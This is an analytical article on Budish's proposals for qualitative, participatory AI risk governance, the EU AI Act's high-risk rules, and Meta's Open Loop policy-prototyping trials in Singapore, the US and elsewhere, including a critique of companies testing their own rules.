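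Programmers feel this pressure first, because they cannot write code for a word like "fair" until someone defines it. In a 2018 tutorial, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presented 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. One possible definition requires a bank to approve the same share of men and women, and another requires it to refuse the same share of creditworthy men and women. Software that satisfies one may fail the other. Narayanan warned against assuming there is a single correct definition, but programmers still have to choose one.

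Companies also add pressure by measuring success with numerical targets. Budish relies here on Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, who interviewed 17 people responsible for ethics at well-known Silicon Valley companies. One of them described turning outside norms into practices the company could use, such as a guideline for screening out problematic business customers, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers warned that checklists could create an "illusion of completion", in which a company ticks every box and considers its ethical work done. Budish saw some of this problem in a checklist from the EU's expert group on AI. It includes a question about whether a company has assessed the effects on fundamental rights, which may take real thought, but also one about whether it has taken steps to increase accuracy, which almost any developer could answer with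 yes.

Regulators and judges want clear rules they can apply. Budish regards all this as law serving technology when it should be the other way around. That is a fair criticism of a checklist, but a less fair one of wanting to know in advance what the law requires. A company deciding whether to build a medical system has good reason to ask whether the system will count as high-risk, and a wrong guess would hurt a small company most.

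### Citizen juries, consensus conferences and the Global Network Initiative

Budish proposes keeping scientific measurements but relying on them less exclusively. A wider group of people would help identify the risks, consider qualitative evidence alongside the numbers, and discuss which risks are acceptable. They would repeat the process as the technology changed.

Budish offers several models from other fields. A citizen jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence and make a recommendation. At a Danish consensus conference, a lay panel questions experts and discusses the subject with them, on the assumption that each side can learn from the other. Constructive technology assessment, which the Dutch have used, involves different groups early in a technology's development. Budish does not compare these models or present evidence that they led to better decisions, so his article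 is more a case for experimenting with them than for choosing any one.

Budish recommends giving participants training, technical assistance and help with bureaucratic procedures, because he and his co-authors had found in their 2015 study of multistakeholder groups that an invitation is of little use to people who lack the means to accept it. He also criticizes the report of the OECD expert group, of which he had been a member, for telling AI developers to identify everyone their systems affect without describing how those people could participate meaningfully.

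Budish uses the Global Network Initiative (GNI) to show that technology companies can work without precise measures. GNI was founded in 2008 to protect human rights in the technology sector, and its members included Facebook, Microsoft and Google. The members committed to broad principles on privacy and freedom of expression, and GNI developed human rights impact assessments and company audits to check their compliance.

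GNI is a useful precedent because it deals with principles that nobody can reduce to a formula. But Budish's main source for its success is an essay that GNI itself published. Because companies join GNI voluntarily, its example shows that large companies will take part in such a process, but not that the process would restrain a company that refused. As further evidence that they are willing to take part, Budish notes that Facebook and Google each sent nearly 20 employees to a 2019 UN forum on internet governance. That may equally show how easily large companies can outnumber everyone else in an open meeting.

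### The costs of a qualitative approach

Budish admits that his approach would be slower and less predictable. A measurement of hormones in beef means the same thing everywhere, but two countries that include their own values in an assessment may reach different conclusions in good faith. A company could then face different rules in each market for the same system.

Bad faith is a more serious danger. A government can disguise protection of its farmers or software companies from foreign competition as concern about risk, and a looser definition makes the pretense harder to expose. People may also fear a technology only because it is new. Budish asks how officials should weigh such fears against data that contradict them, but says only that experience in other fields suggests the problem can be overcome. This is the largest gap in his proposal, because any official who ran a citizen jury would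 have to answer the question.

Budish draws his defense of inconsistency from a lawsuit over Agent Orange, a herbicide containing dioxin to which American servicemen were exposed in the Vietnam War. A court refused to admit some of the plaintiffs' evidence because no scientific proof connected the chemical to their illnesses. In 1986 the law professor Charles Nesson objected that requiring statistical proof would largely protect companies that negligently exposed people to toxins. If juries weighed the uncertain evidence themselves, some would reach different verdicts, but Nesson thought people would mind this less if the results seemed just. Budish wants AI governance to tolerate some inconsistency for the same reason.

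The comparison has limits. A jury decides one case after the harm has happened, and a strange verdict mainly affects the parties. A regulator sets rules beforehand for thousands of companies and the people who use their products, so inconsistent decisions do more damage. Budish's argument works best for judgments about particular systems, such as whether a city should use a certain tool in its courts.

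### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

Budish assumes that managing risk, if governments do it well, may be the best way to govern AI. Kaminski questions this in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She agrees with him that risk regulation handles unquantifiable harms badly and can disguise policy choices as technical ones. But she argues that such regulation usually assumes people will adopt the technology, so regulators try to fix a system when they should sometimes ask whether anyone ought to use it.

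Her other main concern is that risk regulation typically does not compensate people who get hurt. The light version common in AI law also lacks the feedback from lawsuits, where each successful claim gives companies a reason to change what they do. Attempts to make risk regulation more responsive may give the regulated industry too much influence.

Wider participation would answer only some of these objections. A citizen jury could recommend against using a system at all, if officials let it consider the question, but it could not pay an injured person's medical bills. The Agent Orange case supports Kaminski, because the veterans sought compensation for harm that had already happened, and no risk assessment would have provided that compensation.

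She also divides the field more finely than Budish does, into four models. One is the heavily quantitative assessment that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. Another uses assessments for democratic oversight, as the US National Environmental Policy Act does, and is the closest to what Budish wants. In a third, which she associates with Britain, regulators concentrate on the greatest risks. The last is enterprise risk management, in which organizations manage their own risks, with standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as her example. The distinction is useful because a company could consult widely and use plenty of qualitative evidence while remaining accountable only to itself.

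### What became of the AI Act's high-risk categories

The most important law Budish examined was the AI Act, which was still a draft. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with four categories of AI system. It would ban some particularly dangerous practices and require risk management, documentation and a compliance assessment for high-risk systems. Chatbots and certain other systems would have to meet transparency requirements, and all other systems would face no new duties.

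The draft named eight areas in which systems could be high-risk, including education, employment and critical infrastructure. The Commission could add a system within those areas if it posed at least as much risk as the systems already listed. It would consider factors such as how many people the system might harm and whether they could reverse the outcome. Budish noted that the draft left the comparison to the Commission. The Commission would have to decide, for example, how an unfair exam grade compares with a failure in the water supply.

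The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with the same basic structure and eight high-risk areas, and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a definition Budish had found missing elsewhere. This is close to the formula that Renn and his colleagues considered inadequate for many risks. But the Act applies it to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so someone still has to judge how severe a violation of privacy or equality is.

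Under the final EU AI Act, a system in one of the eight high-risk areas is exempt from the high-risk category if its developer judges, and documents, that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Public bodies and some businesses must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but the Act's nonbinding preamble says only that they could involve representatives of those people. Budish had complained about this gap between praising participation and giving anyone the power to influence the result.

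Most of the duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those for the eight listed areas to December 2027 and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, to August 2, 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

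## Work at Meta and the Open Loop programme

Budish had left Harvard by the time *AI's Risky Business* appeared in August 2021, and he moved to public policy at Meta. The public record doesn't establish when he joined, what his title was, whether he is still there or what policy positions he took. Lawfare and the OECD still list him in his Harvard job.

Meta has published far more about Open Loop, a program in which companies try out rules for AI and report on how it went. Open Loop covers two of Budish's main subjects, explanation and risk, but there is no basis for attributing its findings to him. He is not among the people thanked in the report on its Singapore trial, and other Meta employees have represented the program in public. Laura Galindo, a privacy policy manager, spoke for Meta on a panel about policy experiments, according to the Privacy Security Academy's listing, and NIST's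 *Speaker Bios* identifies another colleague as the leader of Meta's work on Open Loop.

### How policy prototyping works

Open Loop uses policy prototyping, a method borrowed from product design. A manufacturer might give a rough version of a product to a few users before making thousands, and policy prototyping does the same with a rule.

Suppose a government wants lenders to explain every refusal in plain language. Open Loop's organizers write the rule as a short document that a company could follow, or condense an existing text into one. They recruit companies that make or use AI, and each applies the document to one of its products. One lender might find that its software produces a score but no reasons, and another that its customers don't understand the reasons it gives. The organizers collect these experiences through interviews, small tasks and workshops. According to Facebook's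 *Introducing Open Loop*, they ask how clear, applicable and effective the document is, revise it with the participants and send recommendations to policymakers.

The 2017 working group left open whether the explanations it recommended were feasible, a question that suits Open Loop's method. In Singapore, the programme asked companies to build explanations for real products.

### The Singapore trial of AI explanations, 2020 to 2021

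Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and later added a self-assessment guide. Both are voluntary. According to the framework, companies that use AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, even though nobody can do so perfectly. From April 2020 to March 2021, Meta tested the guidance with Singapore's media regulator and Personal Data Protection Commission. *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Andrade, 2022) reports the results.

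Open Loop counts twelve companies in the trial, although one was a polytechnic. Meta, which designed the trial, was also one of the twelve. Of the other eleven, six were in Singapore, three in Indonesia, and one each in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They included the travel-booking company Traveloka and the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte.

The organizers condensed Singapore's guidance on explanation, and each participant decided who would receive its explanation, in what setting, for what purpose and with what content. These choices matter because an engineer looking for a fault needs different information from a customer who has been refused a service. According to Andrade, companies mostly used explanation tools for engineers. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* separately found that people who build AI systems also focused on accuracy and debugging rather than on helping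 affected people understand decisions.

The participants began by assessing the text. They then built their explanations in code, designed the user screens and tested them with people from the intended audience. The organizers followed the work through a phone and desktop app, sending questions, setting small tasks, and requesting short videos and interviews. They also gave the participants mentoring, a software platform for running AI systems and a technical guide to explanation methods.

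The participants found the text clear but doubted they could act on it. They wanted instructions for developers at each stage of building a product. This is the trial's most credible finding, because the participants had far more help than an ordinary company would get. A small company with only the published framework would probably struggle more.

The evidence that the guidance worked is weaker. Andrade defines an effective policy as one that achieves its goals, which here meant explainable, transparent and fair decisions. But the participants called the text effective because it made developers more aware of their responsibilities and helped companies identify the main risks. Both may be useful first steps, but a developer who is aware of their responsibilities can still produce an explanation that nobody understands. Every participant also received both the text and the mentoring, so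 the trial could not separate their effects.

Building the explanations revealed several conflicts. An explanation can help a fraudster evade a system, expose a company's intellectual property, or require a simpler and less accurate model. It can also disclose a lot without helping anyone understand. The 2017 working group had expected some loss of accuracy, but it thought companies could explain their decisions without giving up their trade secrets.

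This difference may be partly due to definitions. Andrade defines transparency as an outsider's access to the algorithm, training data or model, and considers it a prerequisite for understanding how AI works. The working group relied on outside testing instead. On that view, a company worried about its secrets should give testers more access to the running system and less to its code.

The participants also discussed a "principle of equivalence", under which AI decisions would meet the same standards of disclosure as human ones. Budish and his co-authors had recommended almost the same thing in 2017. The resemblance doesn't show that he influenced the trial, which began while he was still at Harvard.

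Andrade made five recommendations to policymakers:

- Encourage reliable ways of estimating what explanations cost and what they are worth to a company.
- Tailor guidance to particular kinds of companies and uses.
- Support it with toolkits, certificates and training.
- Work with companies on new ways to write and publicize policy.
- Run more policy experiments and assess their impact more consistently.

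The recommendation on costs shows that an earlier problem remained. The working group had little data on what explanations cost, and three years later, companies that had just built some still lacked a reliable way to calculate it. The requests for tailored guidance and toolkits follow directly from the participants' difficulties. The recommendations for more collaboration and more experiments need stronger evidence than one trial can supply, because they would also give companies like Meta a larger part in writing policy.

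In 2022 Singapore launched A.I. Verify, a testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. It is the kind of practical aid the trial's participants had asked for. Yeong Zee Kin, then Singapore's deputy personal data protection commissioner, mentions it in the foreword to Andrade's report but does not attribute it to the trial.

### The US trial of the NIST framework, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, Meta and the consulting firm Accenture launched Open Loop's first American trial. The trial tested the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST had released the framework for voluntary use that January.

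The framework divides the work into four functions. An organization sets policies and assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), analyzes the risks ("measure"), and decides which to reduce, accept or avoid ("manage"). The organization can measure risk with numbers, qualitative methods or both, which allows the kind of assessment Budish favored in 2021.

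NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular setting or technology, such as generative AI. NIST says a profile depends partly on the user's own "risk tolerance". Two hospitals could therefore follow the same guidance for a system that summarizes patient records, and one could accept an error rate that the other would refuse. Kaminski calls this approach enterprise risk management.

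According to Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*, the trial's first phase ran from January to April 2024 and involved 40 companies, including startups, large multinationals and firms that sell AI risk services. Some participants were senior decision-makers and others worked on safety, compliance or development. Their discussions and workshops concentrated on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the risk from synthetic content, such as a fake recording of a politician. Both subjects were of particular interest to NIST.

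The trial also had a group of outside experts. *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program on Generative AI* (Ithier, 2024) announced that LGBT Tech was a member. Companies were therefore not the only ones with a say, although expert advisers have less influence on a trial than the organizers who choose its subject and write its report.

Open Loop published a second report in November 2024, after companies had analyzed NIST's draft profile for generative AI and started to apply it. The companies wanted NIST to define the AI value chain, meaning the businesses involved in a system and each one's responsibilities. They also wanted international standards to be flexible enough for companies to base decisions on how they used generative AI.

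The request for definitions points to a real gap. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot gives a customer false information about a loan, the bank needs to know which tests it was responsible for. But Meta has a stake in the answer, because it releases models for other companies to build on, and a definition that puts more responsibility on those companies leaves less with Meta. The request for flexibility is weaker evidence of a fault in the guidance, because nearly any company would prefer more discretion, whether or not the existing rules were too rigid.

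The second report also came late. NIST had issued the final profile in July 2024, so the report could affect only future revisions, although participants may have sent their comments earlier.

Companies and groups outside the trial could comment through NIST's public consultation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, did so in February 2024, arguing that organizations should manage the risks of generative AI as part of their general AI governance rather than under a separate framework (CDT, 2024). A trial of whether companies can use a generative AI profile is poorly placed to test that argument, because it assumes a profile is needed.

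In March 2024, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Meta (2024) called for standard evaluations and thresholds so that risk could be measured "quantitatively and consistently". Budish had criticized heavy reliance on such measures in 2021. There is no evidence that he helped write Meta's comments or had changed his mind.

### Trials in Europe, Mexico, India and Britain

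In late 2020, Open Loop tested a method in Europe for assessing the impact of automated decisions, and it later tested parts of the draft AI Act there with more than 50 companies, as its *Program Overview* describes. Ten Mexican companies tested a framework and playbook for explaining AI between February and August 2021. Meta ran that trial with C Minds and the Inter-American Development Bank, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*. In January 2023, Meta and two partners began a trial in India to develop a way for AI companies to involve people with a stake in their systems. A British trial that began in September 2024 examined the competition authority's principles for AI and competition among makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

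Companies in both the European trial of the AI Act and the American trial had difficulty with the division of responsibility, which suggests the problem was not specific to NIST's wording. According to Open Loop, an April 2023 report from the European trial proposed an alternative to the draft Act's categories of provider, importer and user. The British trial had the clearest conflict of interest, since Meta makes foundation models and was gathering evidence about competition in its own market.

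### How far to trust a company's trial of its own rules

Companies are good judges of whether a rule is workable. A regulator can write a rule that lawyers understand without noticing that developers won't know when to apply it. Meta's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, defends Open Loop on this ground in a foreword to the Singapore report, arguing that such trials let legislators assess how their proposals would affect people and businesses before enacting them. She is right about narrow questions, such as whether a developer can follow an instruction.

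But Meta helps choose which rules to test and which questions to ask, and it is subject to many of the rules itself. Government partners limit its control. In Singapore, the authorities joined the main stages of the trial and could challenge a conclusion they thought unfair. But they also had a stake in the trial, because it tested their own framework and one of its stated goals was to encourage companies to adopt it. This gave them less reason to examine whether the framework was worth having.

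Volunteers may also differ from the companies that a rule would bind. In an invented example, a rule will apply to 1,000 companies, and 300 of them can easily comply because they already have staff who can explain AI decisions. Nine of these 300 volunteer for a trial, along with three of the other 700. The organizers will find that nine of the twelve participants, or 75 percent, can easily comply, when the true figure is 30 percent. The trial could instead underestimate the figure if companies with complaints are keener to take part. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the result look more reliable but would not remove the bias.

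Companies also know less about the benefits of a rule than about its costs. A lender can estimate how many hours its engineers spent on an explanation, but a refused applicant is a better judge of whether it helped her find an error. The Singapore participants did test their explanations on people from the intended audience, which is better than asking only developers. But the companies had already designed those explanations, whereas Budish had wanted affected people to take part from the first step of assessing a risk.

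There appears to be no independent evaluation of Open Loop. An evaluator could start by comparing each rule before and after a trial to see which recommendations the regulator adopted. A stronger test would randomly assign companies either the original or the revised guidance, then ask people to use the companies' explanations without knowing which guidance each company had followed. If people spotted a wrongly entered income more often with explanations written under the revised guidance, that would be good evidence that the trial had improved the rule.

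Regulators could also run the experiments themselves. Georgetown Law's *Just Released* describes a paper by Julie Cohen, Nina-Simone Edwards, Meg Leta Jones and Paul Ohm that proposes several tools for this, including continuous adversarial testing and policy sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out rules). A regulator with legal authority could include reluctant companies as well as willing ones, but it would need its own engineers to run the experiments well.
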